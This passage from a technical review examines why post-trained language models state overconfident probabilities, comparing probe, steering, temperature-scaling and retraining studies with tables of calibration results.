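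Stated confidence can also be less informative than token probabilities about whether an answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises results from Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities tracked correctness once they were recalibrated.

Tuning could therefore make stated confidence worse either by destroying the information about correctness or by leaving that information intact but changing how it affects the stated number.

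### The truthfulness direction before and after tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* provides evidence against the first possibility. The researchers gave models simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and computed a truthfulness direction from the activations at the last token of the prompt:

t = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

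To classify a new statement with activation h, they converted its dot product with t into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−h · t))

They computed t from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The last two columns show how well the base model's direction and the tuned model's direction classify statements when applied to the tuned model's activations.

| Statements (Llama 3.1 8B) | Base model, own direction | Tuned model, own direction | Tuned model, base direction |
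|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction did at most 2.3 points worse than the tuned model's own direction, and 0.6 points better on average. It transferred equally well to a version with only instruction tuning. It was also about as effective as the tuned model's own direction when researchers added it to that model's activations to flip answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The two effects were within 0.04 of each other, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

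The same approach did detect a change in refusal, so the stability of the truthfulness direction is not just a result of the method. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction lowered them only to 95%.

However, this direction doesn't provide a calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy. The test checks only whether p is above or below 50%, so it measures accuracy, not calibration.

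The statements are also short, unambiguous and already in the prompt, whereas a model estimating its own accuracy must judge an answer it has just produced, often to a question at the edge of its knowledge. If a model has learned a common misconception, its activations may mark the misconception as true just as strongly as a real fact. The results show that tuning preserves a distinction between true and false, but not that it preserves the degrees of uncertainty that calibration requires.

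### Reading correctness from tuned models

Other studies train probes directly on whether the model's own answers were right. Xi and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the same formula as the truthfulness test except that the weights and an added offset are learned. They trained the probe on the activation just before the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, then applied it to other tests with 1,000 questions and ten answers per question.

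In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models that forecast news events. Two were general GLM models, and the third, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had received further reinforcement learning for forecasting.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
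| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Comparing ECE favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and a probe can get a low ECE just by learning the average accuracy. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, is a better test of whether the activations contain more information than the stated number. By this measure, Eternis-Forecaster's activations don't, and the probe's lower ECE reflects only a better scale. For the other models, the probe also separates right from wrong answers better than the stated number does, but for GLM-4.7-Flash this advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed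 responses that had revealed the answer during the reasoning.

The EntityQuestions result is the hardest to explain by saying the probe only learned the model's average accuracy on TriviaQA. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 27% of the EntityQuestions, so a probe that always predicted the TriviaQA average would have had an ECE of about 0.46 on EntityQuestions.

Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that a model's internal signals track correctness better than its stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains, with lower ECE after the model had written its solution than before. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that activations clearly showed when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but its stated confidence mostly reflected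 whether the output looked plausible.

The probes mainly detect which questions a model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, AUROC fell to about 0.65, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, although they still helped separate two answers to the same question. A probe that recognises hard questions can be well calibrated and still be poor at choosing among answers.

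A probe may also pick up something visible in the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models write freely, ten surface features of the answer predict correctness at least as well as probes do. They therefore built a test in which the model had to say in one word whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid because of a single change in meaning.

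The small tuned model Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. Most of the information had reached the output, but the logit differences were all shifted too far toward "yes".

Suppose the "yes" logit exceeds the "no" logit by about 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model answers "yes" to both, but subtracting 5 from every difference makes all the answers right. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never changes which answer ranks first. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single correction of this kind on other proofs, which raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8B model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the logits'. A large gap between a probe and a model's answers may therefore come from one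 misplaced threshold at the output rather than from information that never reaches the output.

### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make stated confidence too high. They studied two tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MMLU and on two datasets that ask for short factual answers, PopQA and NQ-Open. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second step.

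To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, they compared two sets of logits:

score = average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of six low numbers (0 to 30)

They then replaced the model's wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones. In some cases the score fell sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the drop. The estimate multiplies the change in what the connection carries by how sensitive the score is to that change.

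In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the strongest components were almost all MLPs in layers 24 to 35 (counting from 0). In Llama, which has 28 layers, they were two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLPs from layer 14 onwards. At least eight of Qwen's ten strongest components on PopQA were also among the ten strongest on each of the other tests. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the score on PopQA and NQ-Open.

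The last MLP is among the strongest components in both models, and it contains the entropy neurons. Zhao and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, so their results don't show whether those neurons contribute. The neurons could contribute, because a neuron that shrinks all logits also shrinks the difference between the logits of the high and low numbers.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether changing these components improves calibration by intervening on the ten strongest in two ways. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the runs with corrected answers. Steering subtracted a fraction, α, of the average difference between the original and corrected runs. The table gives ECE on each full test, with the best value of α.

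| Model and test | Original | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

The intervention took place after the model had answered, so it couldn't change accuracy or the probabilities with which the model chose its answer.

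Both methods helped least on MMLU, where mean ablation barely changed the ECE. Mean ablation also made little difference for a 7B version of Qwen on NQ-Open, where the ECE went from 0.626 to 0.615, while steering reduced it to 0.109. A low ECE can be misleading. As α rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. Average confidence had moved closer to accuracy, but the individual ratings had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

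Zhao and colleagues compared their interventions with standard recalibration but not with the same changes to random components, so the improvement alone doesn't show that these ten components cause the problem. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to correctness on labelled answers, had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases they compared. Cutting connections and replacing single components provide stronger evidence, because these changes directly altered the preference for high numbers.

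A further test, on questions Qwen had answered wrongly, suggests that these components don't respond to whether an answer is correct. In one example, Qwen had given a politician's occupation as "architect". Inserting the true answer lowered the score by 8.5 on average, and inserting another plausible but wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7. The ten strongest components were the same in both conditions.

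Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. But the inserted answers were also in the assistant's turn, and the model was less confident in them. Confidence seems to depend on whether the model would have given the answer by itself. This effect goes beyond the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, which came from which turn an answer appeared in. The effect also applies only to cases chosen because the true answer lowered confidence. Where the true answer raised confidence, the same method found a completely different set of ten components.

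Zhao and colleagues studied only tuned models. They suggest that post-training may strengthen a tendency towards high confidence, and propose comparing pretrained, instruction-tuned and RLHF checkpoints next. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether these components arose in post-training or were already present after pretraining.

### Steering with a direction from the base model

Miao and Ungar compared base and tuned models using directions in the residual stream instead of individual components. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular.

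Two probes can have perpendicular weights even when the quantities they measure are correlated. For example, if one probe reads the first entry of a vector and another reads the second, their outputs will be highly correlated if the two entries usually rise and fall together. When Miao and Ungar instead compared differences between average activations, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and fell to −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. The apparent separation between accuracy and stated confidence therefore depends on both the method and the prompt. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests why token position matters too. According to Miao and Ungar's description of that work, models store a confidence signal at tokens next to the answer and retrieve it when they state a number.

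To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar prompted the model with each question under 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model's stated confidence was below 25% from the average when it was above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. They computed this vector in each base model and added it to the activations of the tuned version. A strength of 0.75 means the added vector is three-quarters as long as an average activation.

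| Tuned model | Stated confidence at −0.75 | At −0.25 | Unsteered | At +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 87% | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 86% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 38% | 50% | 63% | 90% |

The base model's direction therefore still controls stated confidence after tuning. In Qwen and Llama, however, pushing downwards along it lowered confidence much only when the push was large. Adding such a large vector could disturb much else in the model. Comparing the base model's vector with the tuned model's own vector and with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the original mechanism remains.

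Miao and Ungar also used steering to make stated confidence match accuracy. For each question, a probe estimated the chance of a correct answer, and they chose the steering strength that would make the model state that number. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. These appear to be the base versions, since the results are listed under those names. Accuracy was unaffected because the model solved the problems in a separate run, but it fell when they steered the model while it was solving them. Because the probe supplied the target, the low ECE confirms that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model would use it without help.

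### Lost information or a faulty readout

These results make it plausible that tuned models state poorly calibrated confidence because information about correctness doesn't properly reach the stated number. They are much weaker evidence that post-training caused this. The near-perpendicular directions were found in a base model, and base models also state poorly calibrated percentages, so at least part of the problem predates post-training.

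Tuning may have removed information about correctness even if a probe still works well in the tuned model. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 in the base model and 0.80 in the tuned model, where stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. The tuned model's stated confidence reflects less information than its activations contain, but tuning has also removed some of that information. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes before and after calibration training and found AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.93 on mathematics, but they started from Qwen3-8B, which was already tuned. They also warn against concluding that training leaves the representations unchanged, because the probe's training data overlapped with the data used to train the calibrated model.

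Training can change the readout. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write answers with stated confidence, replaced the stated numbers with the probe's estimates, and fine-tuned the corresponding base model on the edited answers. On three tests other than TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model's average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for Qwen3-14B. When they kept the original numbers, the fine-tuned model was nearly as miscalibrated as Qwen3-14B. A base model can therefore learn to state too much confidence by imitation, although this doesn't show that Qwen3-14B became overconfident this way.

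Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, changed the readout with reinforcement learning. Their reward for a stated confidence p was 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the answer has a probability a of being right, the expected reward is

a(2p − p²) − (1 − a)p² = 2ap − p² = a² − (p − a)²

which is highest when p equals a. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The geometry of the model's activations changed little, and its predictions changed most at the digits of the stated confidence. The researchers infer that training mainly changed a late step that turns existing information into a number. A fault in that step would be a natural place for ordinary post-training to do harm, but correcting it by training doesn't reveal how it arose.

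This does not explain the overconfidence in single-letter answers on MMLU, where confidence is measured from token probabilities and the model does not state it. A fault that affects only stated numbers would leave those probabilities unchanged. The two problems could share a cause, but the components that Zhao and colleagues identified have not been tested on answer letters.

A direct test would measure a probe's AUROC and the calibration of stated confidence on the same questions, in a base model and in checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Researchers could then repeat Zhao and colleagues' search for components in each checkpoint. The prompts would need care because the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model comes from post-training. Chen and colleagues avoided both words when they compared base and tuned models. If the probe did equally well at every stage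 while stated confidence got worse, and if restoring the base model's version of the components reversed the decline, post-training would have harmed the readout. If the probe got worse too, repairing the readout could recover only part of the loss.

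## What each explanation implies for repairing calibration

Some methods for repairing a tuned model's calibration rescale its probabilities after tuning, some use the base model's confidence, and others retrain the tuned model. Which methods should work depends on what caused the overconfidence, so their successes and failures give some evidence about the cause.

### What should work under each explanation

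A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, which might suggest that tuning multiplies all the logits by one factor. If so, dividing by that factor would restore the base model's probabilities exactly on every task, and fitting a separate temperature for each question would gain nothing.

If tuning instead left entropy neurons intact but changed their activity, giving them the base model's activations should restore calibration, but copying over their output weights from the base model should not, because those weights have hardly changed. A separate temperature for each question could also work, but a single one would correct only the average. For example, the earlier model's 80% confidence was too high for arithmetic and too low for history. With two options per question, a temperature of 1.64 lowers its confidence in arithmetic to the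 correct 70%, and one of 0.63 raises its confidence in history to the correct 90%. The overall ECE stays at zero, but the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.15.

Token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads shift particular tokens, which a temperature can't undo. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a weakened copy-suppression head then lets A's logit rise by 2:

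| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Tuned model | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Tuned model at temperature 2.9 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Tuned model with 2 subtracted from A's logit | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The temperature repairs the confidence in A, which is all that most versions of ECE count, but gets B and C wrong.

New computation in the late layers would be harder to reverse. Restoring a few confidence regulators should do little, and adjusting the temperature can't restore an answer that the new computation has changed. Swapping in the base model's late layers might help, but Zhou found that the effect of late layers depends heavily on the layers below, so the swap could repair calibration only partly.

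If tuned models are overconfident because their context has changed, the repair is to change the text, such as by removing the chat template or presenting the answer as the user's. If context is the only cause, a base model that reads the tuned model's text should be just as overconfident, so using the base model's confidence in place of the tuned model's should fail.

| Explanation | What should work | What should fail |
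|---|---|---|
| Uniform rise in logit scale | One temperature, on old and new tasks alike | Separate temperatures should add nothing |
| Changed activity of intact entropy neurons | Base activations for these neurons, or a temperature for each input | One temperature on new kinds of input; base output weights |
| Changed strength of frequency or suppression components | Restoring their strength, or correcting individual tokens' logits | Any temperature, for the less likely answers and for changed answers |
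| New late-layer computation | Base late layers, perhaps with base lower layers | Restoring a few regulators; any temperature, for changed answers |
| Changed contexts | A different template, opening or role for the answer | Base confidence computed on the same text |

Retraining on questions with known answers could work under all five explanations, so its success says little about which one is right.

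### How far one temperature goes

A single temperature still works well on recent models when researchers fit it with labelled answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.015 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 in Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma 3 27B. These results are consistent with a uniform rise in logit scale, but they are weak evidence for it, because the researchers fitted the temperature on the same kind of question they tested it on.

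A temperature fitted on one set of questions can calibrate a model less well on another. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures for tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one of four sets of factual questions and applied them to the others. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 higher on average than when the temperature was fitted and applied on the same set.

That failure doesn't rule out a uniform rise, because the base model may be well calibrated on one set and overconfident on another. A temperature that perfectly restored the base model's probabilities would then leave different errors on the two sets. It is better to compare the temperatures that best restore the base model's confidence on each set. If tuning scaled all logits equally, those temperatures should agree even where the resulting ECEs differ.

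Some existing methods use a model's hidden states to predict a correction for each input. Their success would implicate tuning only if they helped the tuned model more than the base model on both the Brier score and ECE. The same condition applies to fitting a separate temperature for each topic.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

A tuned model can be recalibrated without labelled answers by using the base model's probabilities as the target. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a single temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. They found that fitting the temperature on all questions makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers.

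Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives A 95% while the base model gives it 40%. No temperature can bring A below 50%, so an infinitely high temperature comes closest to matching the base model. A few such questions can pull the fitted temperature far too high. The paper states that the best temperature is infinite for any number of options whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share. With more than two options, this isn't always true, because the base model may prefer the tuned model's close second choice.

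Their method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which the base and tuned models agree. A successor, Dual-Align, also uses the other questions. It compares the two models' predictions layer by layer to find the layer where they move apart most sharply. It then chooses a temperature that also makes the tuned model spread support for its answer over the remaining layers about as evenly as the base model does.

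| ECE on MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

DACA probably leaves more overconfidence because questions two models agree on tend to be easier, so a temperature fitted to them is too low for the rest.

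Tan and colleagues' simpler method, BaseCal-ReEval, runs the tuned model's answer through the base model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. This tests the contextual explanation, because both models receive the same text. For tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 and the Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.172. For short factual answers, the text alone therefore does not account for the overconfidence. However, a base model may give lower probabilities to any text it did not generate, which would lower ECE in an overconfident model even if those probabilities were no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

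The base model's own calibration limits this kind of repair. On Natural Questions, another dataset, using the base model to score the same answers reduced ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246. More than half the error remained, so undoing tuning completely would probably not have been enough there. A temperature fitted on labelled data brought ECE down to 0.046.

Tan and colleagues also tried to recover the base model's confidence from the tuned model alone. They trained a linear map from the tuned model's final-layer state to the base model's, and fed the result into the base model's unembedding. On TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.039, close to the 0.031 obtained by running the base model itself. They conclude that tuning does not entirely erase the information needed for calibration.

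The map's average ECE was also practically unchanged on new questions, but it was fairly high. Averaged over the four question sets, the map's ECE for Llama was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for a temperature fitted on the same set. Adding the 0.089 increase from transfer brings the temperature's ECE to about 0.15, still lower than the map's.

### Retraining and the preference-collapse account

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence to "preference collapse". A model trained on pairs of responses comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than people do, and the researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice options.

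The formula for the ideal result of preference training shows how the imbalance can arise. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, and the starting model finds the two equally likely. Under the standard model of preferences, A's reward is higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. With a penalty strength β of 1, the trained model would choose A 70% of the time, as people do. It would choose A 84% of the time with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.1.

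Results by stage partly support this account. In the DACA paper, Luo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and found an ECE of 0.149 after instruction tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. For Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues report 0.163, 0.196 and 0.212 for the same stages. DPO raised the error in both models, but they were already badly calibrated before any preference training. Xiao and colleagues' main experiments don't examine the models' internals, so they can't show how a preference between long responses becomes a preference between answer letters.

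One remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions labeled with the correct answer letters. The evaluation used other questions from the same three sources, as well as ARC-Challenge, a science test not in the training data.

| ECE | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
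| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On ARC-Challenge, the temperature removed about three-quarters of Vicuna's error but only an eighth of Olmo 2's. Tuning may have rescaled confidence more evenly in Vicuna, but the table has no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the difference.

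Fine-tuning kept or improved accuracy in all four models, but it may not have reversed preference collapse. It trains with cross-entropy on the same kind of answer that the test measures, and that loss rewards calibration regardless of what caused the miscalibration. A variant that also trained on the question text raised Tülu's accuracy on the original sources from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, nearly four times as high as with plain fine-tuning.

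A biased reward could harm calibration even without preference collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a hedged and a confident version of the same answer start out equally likely, and the confident one earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.5, the confident version's probability rises to 73%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Correcting the reward model should prevent this. The bias most directly affects an answer's tone and the confidence a model states. Its effect on the probabilities of answer letters is an inference.

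### Rewards for calibration and entropy

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives every wrong answer the same reward, however confident the model is. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for agreement among correct answers and for disagreement among wrong ones. The model answers each question eight times. If four answers are correct and the other four are the same wrong answer, each wrong answer differs from four of the other seven and earns 4/7, or 0.57. If the four wrong answers all differ, each earns 1. The model thus learns to vary its answers when it is wrong, so agreement among its answers becomes a sign that they are correct.

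The study trained three models on 10,000 questions and averaged ECE over four question sets. The comparison includes RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, two methods that reward well-calibrated stated confidence.

| Average ECE | Before this training | Correctness reward only | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt | Agreement reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
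| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.133 | 0.130 |

The figures for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt use stated confidence, while the others use agreement among sampled answers, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Rewarding correctness alone hardly changed average calibration here. On the question set used for training, the agreement reward raised Llama's accuracy from 19% to 27%, only a little below the 31% it reached with the correctness reward.

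Another approach is to keep entropy from falling. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and added the model's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. A positive coefficient rewards entropy and a negative one penalises it. Ordinary training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. A coefficient of −0.001 strengthened both effects, while 0.001 and 0.002 weakened them.

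Jin and colleagues measured average log-probabilities rather than ECE, and claim only a potential correlation between entropy loss and miscalibration. Rescaling the logits alone can also narrow the gap. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 90%, each against one alternative, doubling its logits raises them to 94% and 99%, which roughly halves the gap and keeps their order.

In another run, they adjusted the coefficient during training to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a competition test still rose, and ended higher than without the adjustment. At least in this model, then, reasoning can improve without a large loss of entropy.

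### Correcting answers from activations

Adjusting the temperature can't correct a wrong answer, but a model's activations sometimes hold enough information to do so. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe on these activations to predict how far each option's probability was from the truth, then added the prediction to that probability. If a model gives A 50% and B 30%, and the probe predicts corrections of −20 and +20 points, the answer changes from A to B.

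In three 7B models, this method improved accuracy by about 10% and roughly halved ECE on average. ECE also fell by about half on four tests not used to train the probe. Miao and colleagues call the method steering, but it changes the output probabilities, whereas the steering of stated confidence changes activations. Their results therefore show that activations contain usable information about correctness, but not that changing activations restores a damaged mechanism.

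### Why a working repair does not identify the cause

A temperature can offset damage that rescaling did not cause. In the example with answers A, B and C, the cause was a shift in one token, yet a temperature of 2.9 made the top answer's confidence exactly right. The same may be true of real models. Dual-Align compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer and found that, on questions where their answers differed, they diverged abruptly at an intermediate layer. A uniform rescaling can't produce such a jump, yet a single temperature brought the tuned model's ECE down to 0.015.

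DACA's results for GPT-4o also show that calibration can be improved without identifying which components changed. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used the base versions of three unrelated open models as references. These models never shared GPT-4o's weights, so they can't have shown which of its components had changed. With each reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions still fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080.

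Failed repairs can also mislead. In Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, a temperature fitted with labels lowered ECE only from 0.257 to 0.226, while DACA, which also fits just one temperature, reached 0.070. The weaker result is therefore not good evidence against rescaling. Either the labelled fit went wrong, or the two methods applied their temperatures to different probabilities.

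Retraining can add a new mechanism that compensates for the old fault. Yu and colleagues' agreement reward teaches a model to vary its wrong answers. No one has suggested that tuning damages a component that makes base models vary theirs. Guo and colleagues also show that similar improvements can come with different internal changes. They trained one model to state its confidence and another to write a marker of uncertainty while reasoning. Both became much less likely to make errors without signaling doubt, but only the marker training reshaped the late layers.

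### What a mechanistic account would add in practice

Developers can already correct a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions at inference without losing accuracy. Changing the temperature never changes the top answer, and a temperature fitted with labels greatly reduces expected calibration error (ECE). Restoring the activity of entropy neurons might work equally well, but this is only an inference because none of these corrections acts on the neurons. A mechanistic account would matter most where tuning has changed the answers themselves, since it could show which changes are worth keeping before anyone restores a component.

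Knowing what caused the miscalibration could also help developers predict whether a correction will hold on new kinds of input. In experiments, temperatures transfer unevenly, and some corrections based on activations transfer better to the question sets tested so far. It is still an inference that knowing the cause would help predict these differences. For example, entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small respond to repeated text. If a change in such neurons made a chat model overconfident, a temperature fitted on short questions might be wrong for prompts that quote long documents, so developers could test those prompts first.

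The least settled question is which internal quantity to watch during training. Jin and colleagues showed that entropy and overconfidence moved together across four training settings in one model. But entropy should also fall when a model becomes more accurate, so watching it can lead to false alarms. More specific candidates are the activity of entropy neurons on a fixed set of texts and the share of the residual stream's squared length that lies in the null space. If that share fell while accuracy stayed the same, developers would have reason to suspect that the confidence regulators had changed. No published study appears to have tracked either quantity through post-training, so their value as warning signs is also an inference.
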